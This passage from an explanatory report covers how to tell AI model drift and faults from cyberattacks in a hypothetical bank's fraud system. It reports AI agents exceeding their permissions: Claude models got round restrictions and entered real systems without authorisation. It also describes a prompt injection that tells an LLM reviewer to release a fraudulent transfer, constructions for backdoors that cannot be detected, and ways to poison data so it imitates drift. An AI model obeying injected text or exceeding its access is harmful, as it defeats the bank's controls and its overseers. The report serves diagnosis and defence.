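# Telling model degradation from cyberattack in opaque AI systems, and what it means for incident response

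## What degradation, attack and opacity mean

Deployed AI systems sometimes start to give worse results. The cause may be ordinary, such as a change in customer behavior, a bad update or a supplier swapping one model for another. It may also be an attack, in which someone corrupts the data a system learns from or feeds it inputs designed to fool it. Both can cause the same fall in accuracy, but they call for different responses. A bank that retrains an outdated model on last month's data usually improves it. If an attacker has corrupted that data, however, retraining builds the corruption into the model. Diagnosis, which is separate from identifying the attacker, means deciding whether an incident came from a fault, an attack or an action that an AI agent took without being asked.

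A hypothetical bank's fraud system missed 5% of fraudulent payments in March and 9% in May, and nobody at the bank knows why. A scoring model rates how likely each payment is to be fraud, and the bank stops every payment that scores above a threshold. A language model rented from a supplier reads the file on each stopped payment and releases the ones that look like false alarms. Each month the bank retrains the scoring model on recent payments, which staff label as fraudulent or honest, mostly based on customer complaints. Overnight, an AI agent (software that acts on its own towards a set goal) adjusts the system's rules and the threshold.

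Suppose the bank has 1,000 frauds a month, so misses rose from 50 to 90. That gap is about three and a half times the standard error (the usual size of chance variation in such a difference), so chance is a poor explanation for it. At a bank with 100 frauds a month, the same percentages would be only about one standard error apart, and quite possibly nothing has changed.

### Ordinary causes

Model degradation is a fall in the quality of an AI system's outputs that nobody intended, whatever the technical cause. Much of the discussion concerns drift. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025), a record of discussion among firms, academics and officials, describe model drift as degradation caused by changes in the data or in the relationship between inputs and outputs. Either change could account for the bank's 9%.

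Data drift is a change in the data a model receives. Suppose a fraud detection system misses 2% of card fraud and 20% of fraud on instant transfers. In March, one fraud in six is on a transfer, so the system misses 5% of fraud overall. By May, customers have moved much of their spending to transfers and thieves have followed, so 39% of fraud is on transfers. The system now misses 9% of fraud overall, although its miss rate for each type of payment has not changed.

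Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. In this case, the mix of payments stays as it was in March, but thieves have begun talking customers into sending the money themselves. Transfers from a customer's own phone to a new payee were almost always legitimate, but now they are often fraudulent. The system's miss rate on transfer fraud rises from 20% to 44%, and the total again comes to 9%.

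"Concept drift" is a loose term. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, apply it to any change in data distributions over time. They note that engineers look for drift both to learn when a model needs adapting and to catch malfunctions in the system they are monitoring. An alarm used for both purposes does not show whether the model needs adapting or the system has malfunctioned.

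Three other faults can occur without any change in the world. A data feed can break. If the field for the age of the payee's account stops arriving and a default value of ten years fills the gap, accounts that thieves opened last week look well established. An update can also contain a mistake. If an engineer means to leave the threshold at 0.80 but ships 0.85, payments that score in between go through. Finally, the supplier can replace its language model, without telling anyone, with a version that releases more of the stopped payments. The new version may well be better by the supplier's own measures, which is one reason a customer might not hear about it.

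### Attacks that produce the same number

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks by when they happen and what the attacker has to control. This classification is useful for diagnosis because it indicates where an intruder would have needed access.

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a model learns, so the attacker must control some of that data. At the invented bank, a gang can do this without breaking in. It opens accounts, moves money between them in the pattern it means to use later, and never complains. Staff label those payments honest, the model is retrained on them in April, and in May the real fraud goes through. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how an attacker can also inject poisoned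 records during genuine drift, so that they contradict the real change and hinder the model's adaptation to it. The bank would then face both drift and an attack, and finding the drift would not rule out the attack.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, somebody with access to the training data or training code could train the scoring model to give a low score to any payment whose reference contains an unusual string of characters. As Vassilev and colleagues observe, the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the model's ordinary performance would suffer and users would grow suspicious. The miss rate therefore rises only when the attacker starts using the trigger. Adding 44 fraudulent payments containing the trigger to the usual 1,000 frauds is enough to raise the bank's miss rate from 5% to 9%.

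The same 44 payments could be evasion, which means crafting inputs so that a deployed model gets them wrong, without changing the model. The gang would send small test payments, learn which ones the bank stops, and shape the rest accordingly. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) treats this as a special kind of concept drift in which only the malicious inputs change, and they change in response to the deployed model in order to defeat it. The response to the deployed model is the most useful distinguishing feature. The change is evasion if the thieves made it because they had worked out how this particular model behaves, and ordinary concept drift if they would have made it whatever model the bank ran. Payment records don't show what the thieves would have done against a different model, and every fraudster is trying to get past some control, so the distinction is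 harder to draw in fraud than it would be in, say, medical imaging.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in text that the language model reads, so that it follows them instead of its operator's. For example, a thief might write in the payment reference that the compliance team has already cleared the transfer and that the reviewer should release it. The attack works because the software combines untrusted text and the operator's instructions in a single prompt. To the bank, the model seems to have become too lenient, much as it would after a careless update by the supplier.

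Last, a thief can use a stolen login to change the settings. Vassilev and colleagues leave such break-ins to conventional cybersecurity, but they belong on the bank's list of candidates. If the intruder raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, the system is identical to the one with the faulty update. Provenance, a record of where data, model weights, prompts and software came from and who changed them, could separate the two. But even that may mislead, because the log will show the name of the engineer whose login the thief stole.

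### Why the symptoms overlap

*SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), gives the underlying reason for much of this overlap. Let D be the probability distribution that produces payments together with their true labels, fraud or honest. Training looks for the model with the lowest expected loss, which is the average penalty for wrong answers over D. Since nobody knows D, the training procedure uses the average loss on a sample instead. Good test results therefore carry over to May only if May's payments also come from D. According to the survey, most attacks arise when an adversary modifies D, in training or in use. Drift also modifies D, without any adversary, so one would expect a mismatch between the two months' data in either case.

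The expected loss is an average, so a model can be badly wrong on rare inputs and still test well. An attacker can exploit this with a backdoor, whose trigger is rare by design. A faulty update, a supplier's replacement model or a stolen login can also alter the system without changing D. Stable data would therefore be evidence against drift, but it wouldn't rule out a fault or an attack.

Published guidance draws the boundary between degradation and attack in different places. Vassilev and colleagues exclude design flaws that cause inaccuracy without an adversary. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry project, lists drift and evasion under performance and robustness failures, and data poisoning under security vulnerabilities. Yet its entry on drift metrics lists model poisoning, "concept drift attacks" and ordinary environmental change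 as possible explanations for the same signal. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2025) mentions falling performance twice, once as a result of manipulated data and once as a result of poor training or governance. A team has to know what caused an alarm before it can sort it under these headings.

### When an agent does it unasked

The bank told its overnight agent to reduce the number of honest payments it stops by mistake. The agent could do that by raising the threshold or by creating a list of payees that skip the check. Either would be an unintended model action, a harmful action by an AI agent that neither its operator nor an attacker asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes real cases in which its model Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind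 a token or a fee.

No component has broken, and restoring an earlier version of the scoring model would fix nothing, so this is not a fault, although one could call it that because the bank set a bad goal. It is not an attack either, but it can look like one because the log records a valid login weakening a fraud control in a way that suits thieves. To an outside party, such behaviour may look exactly like an attack. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three organisations in that position, whose real systems Claude models entered without authorisation during tests. The Coalition for Secure AI classes "rogue agentic AI" as a security incident, alongside prompt injection, but its example is an agent that closes a curtain when the user says thanks, which few security teams would consider their responsibility.

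### Four sources of opacity

Opacity is the lack of usable information about why a model gave an output, or about how people built and changed it. Members of the Bank of England's consortium noted that the industry often uses "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably, and that this could impede risk management. Loose terms also make diagnosis harder, because opacity has at least four sources and a remedy for one does not reduce the others.

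A firm may hold all of a model's files and still be unable to explain how the model works. OSFI's *FIFAI II*, the report of a May 2025 workshop that the Canadian banking supervisor co-sponsored, describes even fully open-source models as having billions of parameters that are extremely difficult or impossible to interpret. A bank can therefore see that its model gave a fraudulent transfer a score of 0.3 and let it through, but not whether the low score reflects an outdated pattern the model learned or one that somebody planted. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, warns in its guidance on explainability that the inability to look inside a model can conceal both errors and vulnerabilities.

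Suppliers also withhold facts about what changed and when. The OSFI workshop treated this separately, as a lack of transparency about data, design and algorithms. Someone already knows these facts, which is not true of the workings of a neural network. If the supplier replaced its language model on 12 April, one email could tell the customer. Better interpretability research would not help a customer who lacks that information.

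A third difficulty is that many AI systems give different outputs on identical runs, which makes it hard to tell whether a system has changed. Suppose the language model releases a certain suspicious payment 30% of the time. It released the payment in May, but when the investigator replays the case in June, the model holds it. An unchanged model would also hold the payment in seven replays out of ten. The Coalition for Secure AI tells firms to keep the raw outputs because they cannot count on regenerating them. Comparing rates over many cases works better than replaying one. Firms can do this with a reference set, a fixed and protected set of test inputs with known answers that they run repeatedly to see whether a model has changed.

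Frequent changes to a system also make its failures harder to trace. The bank retrains its model monthly, the agent edits the rules nightly, and staff revise the language model's instructions at irregular intervals. By the time the May complaints are in, the system that missed those payments may no longer exist. Investigators then have to work out which version failed and which of many changes came before the failure. Logs of model names and versions help, but less so when several models pass work to one another. Some members of the Bank of England's consortium stressed how complex it is to find where drift is occurring in such chains of agents.

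These sources combine. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* warns that harmful behaviour can emerge from the interaction of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and user context, so an investigation may narrow the contributing factors without isolating a single defect. Some incidents may therefore have no single cause to identify, even with perfect records.

### Where diagnosis enters incident response

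Firms handle harmful computer events in stages, whose names vary little between manuals. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, here the 9%. Analysis establishes what happened and how far it reaches. Containment limits harm before the cause is known, for instance by isolating a model or returning to an earlier version. Eradication removes the cause, and recovery restores normal service. Learning from the event used to come last. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's guide, now advises firms to apply lessons throughout, because recovery often takes weeks or months instead of the day or two it once took.

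Diagnosis is needed at two points in this sequence, and the earlier one is easy to overlook. Nelson and colleagues distinguish an adverse event, which has a negative consequence "regardless of cause", from a cybersecurity incident, which broadly means a threat to information or systems "without lawful authority" or a breach of law or security policy. Staff declare an incident when an adverse event meets the firm's criteria. So if the bank's 9% comes from data drift, it is an adverse event and the security process may never start. If it comes from poisoning, it is an incident. The guide acknowledges that anomalies can have benign or malicious origins, but somebody still has to make a provisional call on that before the formal response begins. (An agent's unrequested change to the threshold could count as an incident if it broke security policy, even though the guide's examples all feature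 an attacker.)

Microsoft wants firms to have at least one containment action they can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting for the root cause. But the 60 minutes start only when the firm declares an incident, and a bank that attributes its 9% to drift may not declare one.

The bank needs the fuller diagnosis before it can remove the cause. It can correct drift by retraining the model on recent payments, but after poisoning it must first find and delete the corrupted records. It can reset a moved threshold in a minute, but who or what moved it determines whether the bank must also cancel an engineer's login, rewrite the agent's goal or fix its release process.

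## What theory says can and cannot be told apart

When the hypothetical bank's miss rate rises from 5% to 9%, drift, a faulty update or a poisoned training set could each explain the increase. Diagnosis depends on how common each cause is and how likely each is to produce the other evidence the bank sees. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after seeing some evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence under an attack divided by its probability under a fault.

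### Weighing warning signs

Suppose 2% of the bank's alarms come from attacks and the rest from faults. Investigators check whether most of the missed money went to a small group of linked accounts. This warning sign appears in 80% of attacks and 10% of faults. Out of 10,000 alarms, 160 of the 200 attacks and 980 of the 9,800 faults show it. An alarm with the sign therefore has a 14% chance (160 in 1,140) of coming from an attack. A fault is still more likely because faults are 49 times as common as attacks, while the sign is only eight times as common in attacks as in faults.

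A second sign is an unexplained login to the settings, which we assume for simplicity appears at the same rates as the first. If the two signs are independent, 128 attacks and 98 faults show both, and the chance of an attack rises to 57%. In the last column below, the number of attacks triples while the number of faults stays the same.

| Evidence | Attacks | Faults | Chance of attack | Chance if attacks triple |
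|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 200 | 9,800 | 2% | 6% |
| First sign present | 160 | 980 | 14% | 33% |
| Both signs present, independent | 128 | 98 | 57% | 80% |
| First sign absent | 40 | 8,820 | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Two signs are independent if seeing one makes the other no more likely, both among attacks and, separately, among faults. Signs that come from the same data, such as readings from six bank dashboards computed from one payment feed, rarely meet this condition. Suppose the second sign had been that the missed frauds were for similar amounts. Both signs would then come from the payment records, and one harmless quirk, such as a batch of duplicated entries, could produce both. If the second sign appears in 90% of the attacks that show the first and 50% of the faults that show the first, the chance of an attack given both signs is 23%. An investigator who treated the signs as independent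 would get a much higher figure and probably conclude that it was an attack.

A sign may also distinguish one pair of causes but not another. The bank's overnight agent also has a valid login. If its unrequested changes leave unexplained log entries as often as intruders do, finding such an entry makes a fault less likely but doesn't change the relative odds of an intruder and the agent.

The 10% false-positive rate in this example matters as much as the 80%, but published work often omits it. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, observe that results for almost all backdoor defences are reported only on models that contain a backdoor. Without a false-positive rate on clean models, nobody can work out how likely an alarm from such a defence is to be correct.

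### How common attacks are

The 2% is the hardest figure to get. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that correcting for the base rate may require an estimate of how many attacks go unrecognised. For AI systems, the recorded attack rate is probably too low. Each poisoning that a bank files as drift lowers its recorded rate, which makes the next poisoning look more like drift.

The same survey describes a measure that takes the base rate into account. It is the fraction by which a detector's output reduces uncertainty about whether an event is an attack. The first sign in the example catches four attacks in five but reduces this uncertainty by only about 27%.

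Base rates also depend on the unit being counted. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits Stefan Axelsson's argument from 2000 that intrusion detection needs a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher finds that people still misjudge how low that rate must be. Suppose the bank scores individual payments instead of monthly alarms, and 44 payments in a million are part of an attack. A monitor that catches all 44 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others produces about 1,000 false alarms, so 96% of its flags are wrong.

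The starting figure also changes. Martin (2026) reported on 24 November, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials expected a surge but experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. A firm relying on published figures may therefore have been using an outdated rate for some weeks.

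The kind of attack determines how far this should move the bank's 2%. The title of NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* suggests that these attackers use known flaws in ordinary computer systems. That makes a stolen login a likelier explanation for a moved threshold, but it is only weak evidence of poisoned training data. The new attack tools are also easy to detect for now, though the agency warns that stealthier ones may follow. A change in tools would alter the 80% as well as the 2%.

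### The floor under every test

Bayes' rule takes the error rates of a test as given. A separate result limits how good those rates can be.

Let P be the probability distribution of everything a monitor would see under drift, and Q the distribution of what it would see under attack. A test is a rule that reports an attack whenever the observation falls in some set A. Its false-alarm rate is P(A). Its miss rate, meaning here the share of attacks that it takes for drift, is 1 − Q(A). The two add up to 1 − (Q(A) − P(A)). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one set, so whatever A the designer picks,

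false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q).

The distance runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. For the first warning sign, the distance is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the errors of 10% and 20% add up to exactly the minimum of 30%. Pichler and colleagues prove the same bound for backdoor detection, stated as the average of the two errors. They add that a test comparing the likelihood of the observation under P and Q achieves this bound.

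Reaching it requires knowledge of both distributions, and a defender seldom knows what the attack looks like. Pichler and colleagues consider a detector that has the full training data and knows the exact distribution of clean data, but has no information about the attacker. If there are infinitely many possible records, every such detector does no better than guessing against some combination of clean data and attack. This remains true even if the attacker's records must differ substantially from clean ones. If the number of possible records is finite, the detector needs a training set whose size grows with that number, which is feasible only for the smallest tables of data. The theorem applies to detectors meant to work against every attack. Pichler and colleagues state that searches for specific kinds of backdoor can succeed, and many have.

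The bound also depends on how many records are poisoned. If an attacker replaces a fraction γ of N training records, the sum of the errors is at least 1 − γN × TV, where TV is now the distance between a single clean record and a single poisoned one. With ten poisoned records that each differ from clean ones by a distance of 0.05, the sum is at least 50%. With two hundred such records, the bound no longer limits the errors. An attacker who can achieve the goal with a few records therefore has good reason not to add more.

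### Imitating drift, and evidence that is harder to imitate

An attacker who knows what drift looks like can deliberately shrink the distance. Suppose the gang spreads its takings over more accounts, so that the linked-accounts sign appears in only 30% of attacks. The distance falls from 0.7 to 0.2, the errors of any test based on that sign add up to at least 80%, and the chance that an alarm with the sign is an attack falls from 14% to 6%. If the gang gets the rate down to 10%, the same as for faults, the distance is zero and the sign is useless. To do this, the gang has to use more accounts and take smaller sums. Poisoned training records can also imitate drift. According to *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, such records can appear to come from a genuine new pattern, which is what an adaptive model is designed to detect.

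A better algorithm running on the same payments can make better use of the existing distance but cannot increase it, because everything it computes is a function of data the monitor already had. Adding a new kind of evidence can increase it. Before the gang began imitating faults, the payments and access logs together had a distance of 0.77, compared with 0.7 for the payments alone. Once the payments are useless, the logs still provide 0.7, and the minimum sum of the two error rates returns to 30%. But the logs help only against attackers who have to log in. A gang that poisons the training data through its own customer accounts does not change the bank's access logs.

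Cheng et al. (2020), in *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests*, propose a different way to make imitation harder. They note that an attacker who knows exactly how a standard statistical test works can craft data that pass it. In their scheme, the defender transforms both samples with a secret key before comparing them, so the attacker doesn't know which features have to match. This protects against an attacker who matches only the features that a known test checks, but not against one whose poisoned data match the clean data in every respect.

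Whether poison can match clean data that closely and still do damage is partly an open question. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) bounds the chance of missing a poisoned dataset, without assuming what rule the attacker used to create the poison. The method compares conformal prediction sets, the sets of answers that a model cannot exclude at a chosen confidence level. Roughly, poison must change the model's behaviour to be of any use, and that change shows up in these sets. The proof does not rule out poison with exactly the same distribution as clean data.

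### Backdoors that no inspection can find

A supplier who trains the model has more options than an attacker who can only hide an attack in the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any loan approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the application. It could sell this service to applicants. The paper gives two constructions of such a backdoor, which rest on different assumptions.

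The first works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature but anyone can check one. The firm adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component sets the output. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so a customer who can only submit inputs and read outputs has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography already depends on them. However, the construction does not hide the checking component, so someone who can read the model's code or weights might spot it.

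The second construction withstands that inspection too, but for a much narrower class of models. The model computes the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where x is the input, the gᵢ are random vectors, the bᵢ are random shifts and training sets only the weights wᵢ. An honest firm draws the gᵢ from an ordinary bell curve. A dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden direction. Adding the key to x moves every ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ by about one half, apart from whole numbers, which flips the sign of every cosine and with it the decision. The firm runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction, for another kind of network with one hidden layer, relies on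 the hardness of a different statistical problem.

These proofs limit only efficient tests, meaning those that finish in a feasible time. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models may be large, but nobody can compute the test that would exploit it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for certain deep networks. In its construction the distance itself is small, so no amount of computing power would separate the two kinds of model well. This distance shrinks roughly with the square root of m/n, where the network's first layer compresses n input numbers into m. The network must have a random first layer that training never changes, later layers that neither stretch nor squash differences too much, and whole-number inputs within a fixed range. A typical fraud model probably doesn't meet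 these conditions.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that an outsider without the key to the 2022 cosine construction can efficiently find adversarial inputs at least as strong as the ones the backdoor provides, so the backdoor is hidden but gives its owner little advantage. Their own backdoor gives its owner a provable but unusual advantage. It makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which a thief might use to make a suspicious payment look like an honest one.

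For the bank's diagnosis, the main consequence is that a clean inspection of a supplier's model is weak evidence of a clean model. Retraining may not help much either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one with the same outputs, and one extra layer, that ordinary gradient-based training leaves completely unchanged. (A bank that retrained a model and found that no weight had moved ought to be suspicious, of course.)

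### Detecting crafted inputs

An evasion attack does not change the model, so the bank has to examine the inputs. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time is ignored, the gap in difficulty between flagging a crafted input and classifying it correctly is at most a factor of two in the size of the attacker's change. Many researchers had assumed that flagging was the easier task.

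A detector that is robust up to distance ε classifies an unmodified input x correctly, and for any input within ε of x it either gives the right label or rejects the input. Any such detector yields a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust up to ε/2. The classifier runs the detector on its input and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches all points within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and returns that point's label. When the input is within ε/2 of x, the search must succeed, because x is in range and the detector accepts it. Any point the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so the detector labels it correctly.

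The search could take impossibly long, so the theorem doesn't produce a usable classifier, but it is useful for checking claims about detectors. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and Tramèr argues that data has limited robust classifiers more than computing power has. A surprisingly good detector therefore implies a surprisingly good classifier. Of 14 published detectors that he examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any then known. One detector, tested on small photographs, had a claimed accuracy of 75% against changes of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, when the best actual classifier reached 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later researchers broke several of them with attacks designed to defeat them. If a vendor says its filter reliably catches crafted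 payments, that implies a far better fraud model is possible, and a bank could reasonably ask why the vendor isn't selling one.

The theorem doesn't make detection impossible. It assumes that the crafted input is a small change to a legitimate one, so it has little bearing on prompt injection, which is usually a whole new instruction. It also assumes that the detector classifies each input separately, so it doesn't cover evidence from a sequence of inputs, such as the test payments a gang sends to learn what the bank stops.

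### What becomes possible once an attack begins

The undetectable-backdoor theorems concern a model that someone inspects before anyone has used the backdoor. After the gang has used it, the bank also has suspicious payments to inspect. In the cosine construction, the key is the difference between the original input and the changed one, so a single such pair reveals it.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study whether a defender can tell if a given input triggers a backdoor. In their game, the attacker alters a model so that it disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs, including the trigger. The defender learns from other examples labelled by the altered model and tries to predict the original model's answer on the suspicious input. Few of those examples are corrupt, so a mismatch between the prediction and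 the altered model's answer suggests that the input is a trigger. Repeating this with fresh examples and taking a majority vote reduces the error.

With unlimited computing power, this works when ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a class of models can fit. With realistic computing power, it works for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently but, under certain cryptographic assumptions, fails for classes rich enough to contain obfuscated programs. The trigger in this game is also chosen at random, which favours the defender. Real attackers choose their own triggers, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that allowing this in the game would make undetectable backdoors too easy.

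What a defender can detect also depends on how the attacker got in. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose secret reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned training data. If that data is enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with this argument. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together, and when it was a cryptographically hard key, both stayed at chance.

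This result doesn't hold against a supplier who sets the weights or the random numbers directly. It also assumes that the defender can read the model, knows the training procedure and has the labelled examples. If the gang's poisoned data included 500 trigger payments and the bank has found 44, the guarantee doesn't yet apply. Even so, the result gives a bank a reason to establish early who could have altered which parts of the system, because it may be able to reconstruct a backdoor planted through customer accounts, while one planted by the supplier may be beyond any analysis.

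Defenders can remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, which cancels small malicious changes. This method fails if the attacker can make changes larger than the noise. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains that it also fails if the attacker corrupts the model's answers on all inputs close to a chosen one.

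The paper's alternative is to query the model far from the suspicious input. Its example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the method picks a random u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers, which cancels u. Each of the three calls fails 15% of the time, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of u is almost certainly right. The method does not reveal which inputs were bad. The paper compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

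The method relies on a rule that connects the true answer for one input to the true answers for others, as in addition. Goldwasser and colleagues prove comparable results where the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain simple logical rules such as shallow decision trees. It is doubtful that fraud follows any such rule closely enough, particularly while it is drifting. A bank that cleaned its model this way would still not know whether anyone had attacked the model.

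## Experiments with monitors that watch a model's data and errors

The simplest way to monitor a deployed model is to count its mistakes. An error-rate alarm compares the model's recent answers with the correct labels and goes off when its error rate rises by more than chance would explain. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004, measures that rise as a number of standard errors. The increase in the hypothetical bank's error rate from 5% to 9% would set off the alarm whatever the cause. EDDM, a variant from 2006, tracks the gap between consecutive errors, which makes it more sensitive to gradual change and less sensitive to sudden change. ADWIN (2007) splits a window of recent results in two and raises an alarm when the averages of the two parts differ too much.

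These alarms need correct labels. The bank's labels depend on customer complaints, so they arrive late, and if a gang never complains, the alarms have no errors to count.

Other monitors need no labels. A two-sample test checks whether this month's inputs and those of a reference month could plausibly have come from the same distribution. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), such tests on inputs detect data drift, while concept drift calls for a test on the model's errors. For instance, when thieves began talking the bank's customers into sending money themselves, a test on the mix of payments would have found nothing. For this reason, *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes concept drift as harder to observe and more damaging than data drift. Tests on inputs can also raise false alarms, because inputs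 can shift detectably without any loss of performance, according to *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of systems that moderate toxic text.

### The population stability index

In credit scoring, the most widely used measure of change in a population is the population stability index (PSI), according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). It sorts cases into bins and compares each bin's actual share, a, with its expected share, e, from a reference period:

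PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e).

Suppose small, medium and large payments made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the bank's payments in March, and 40%, 30% and 30% in May. Small payments contribute −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022, medium ones nothing, and large ones 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041, so the index is about 0.063. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and an index of 0.25 or more means a substantial one, so the bank would probably take no action.

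Customers may have started making larger payments, but an attacker could also produce the same index. Suppose customers made 1,000 payments in exactly the March proportions and an attacker added 75 medium and 175 large ones, a fifth of the new total. The 1,250 payments would then consist of 500 small, 375 medium and 375 large ones, which is again 40%, 30% and 30%, and the index would again be 0.063. The formula uses only the shares, so no threshold could separate the two cases.

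The usual thresholds are also a poor guide to whether anything has changed at all. As *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* explains, the right cut-off depends on the number of cases and the number of bins. Chance alone would produce an index of 0.063 or more nearly half the time with 50 payments in each month, but less than once in a million times with 1,000. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a shift designed to give an index of about 0.25, and 27.5% of the simulated datasets still scored below that cut-off. A single payment of an entirely new type also makes the index infinite if its bin was empty in the reference period.

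### Attacks that exploit the alarm

In streaming systems, which update a model as records arrive, an alarm often changes the model automatically. Many detectors have a warning level, at which the system starts saving recent records, and an alarm level, at which it replaces the model with one trained on those records. An attacker who can set off the alarm may therefore also supply part of the new model's training data.

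Łukasz Korycki and Bartosz Krawczyk's *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* is an early account of this problem. It uses "adversarial concept drift" for poisoned data that either imitates a real change or contradicts one. According to the paper, scattered poisoned records do not usually cause a false alarm but can slow a model's adaptation to real drift. A batch of records that forms a coherent false pattern can cause false alarms and slow adaptation, and outlier filters tend to miss it because the records resemble one another. False patterns also waste money when a firm pays experts to label only its most informative records, since the fakes look informative.

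The proposed detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress records and reconstruct them. When the data change, the reconstructions get worse. The detector tracks the trend in this error and raises an alarm when the trend in one batch of records no longer helps to predict the trend in the next. To limit the effect of poisoned data, the detector gives extreme records less weight in training and uses a gate that blocks input values that look like noise.

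Korycki and Krawczyk compared this detector with five standard ones on 12 data streams, each with between one and ten million records. They either flipped the labels of 5% to 25% of the records at random or inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 records each. The new detector ranked first on every stream under both attacks, even when only 5% to 30% of the records had labels. The paper defines its robustness score as a loss but treats higher values as better, so the rankings are easier to interpret than the scores. Under the heaviest pattern attack, classifiers that relied on the standard detectors did worse than random guessing, even though the 25,000 inserted records amounted to at most 2.5% of the original stream. Without the two additions, the new detector was only slightly better than the standard ones.

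The main limitation for diagnosis is that this detector never reports an attack; it suppresses suspect records and reports whatever drift remains. The design also assumes that attack records are a small and perhaps periodic part of the stream, while real drift becomes increasingly common. A new fraud technique also starts small, so a bank using this detector might be slow to learn about it. Random label flips only crudely simulate a gang choosing which payments to disguise.

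Ordinary alarms have not done any better in more recent tests. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned the training data of five streaming classifiers that detect intrusions in networks of connected devices, and counted EDDM's alarms. With a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, EDDM gave 13 alarms on clean data and 13 when 40% of the training labels were wrong. The tree's reported accuracy and precision are the same as if it had put every record in the most common class, which probably explains why the wrong labels made no difference. With leveraging bagging, which combines many such trees, EDDM gave no alarms on clean data, 24 when 40% of the training records contained added noise, and none when every record did.

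Nwokoye and colleagues also checked whether those 24 alarms coincided with poisoned records, and only one did. If poison made up 40% of the monitored records, about ten should have coincided by chance, so the low figure may reflect how the experiment matched alarms to records. The alarm counts are enough to support their conclusion that a drift alarm does not prove poisoning.

### Drift that produces no alarm

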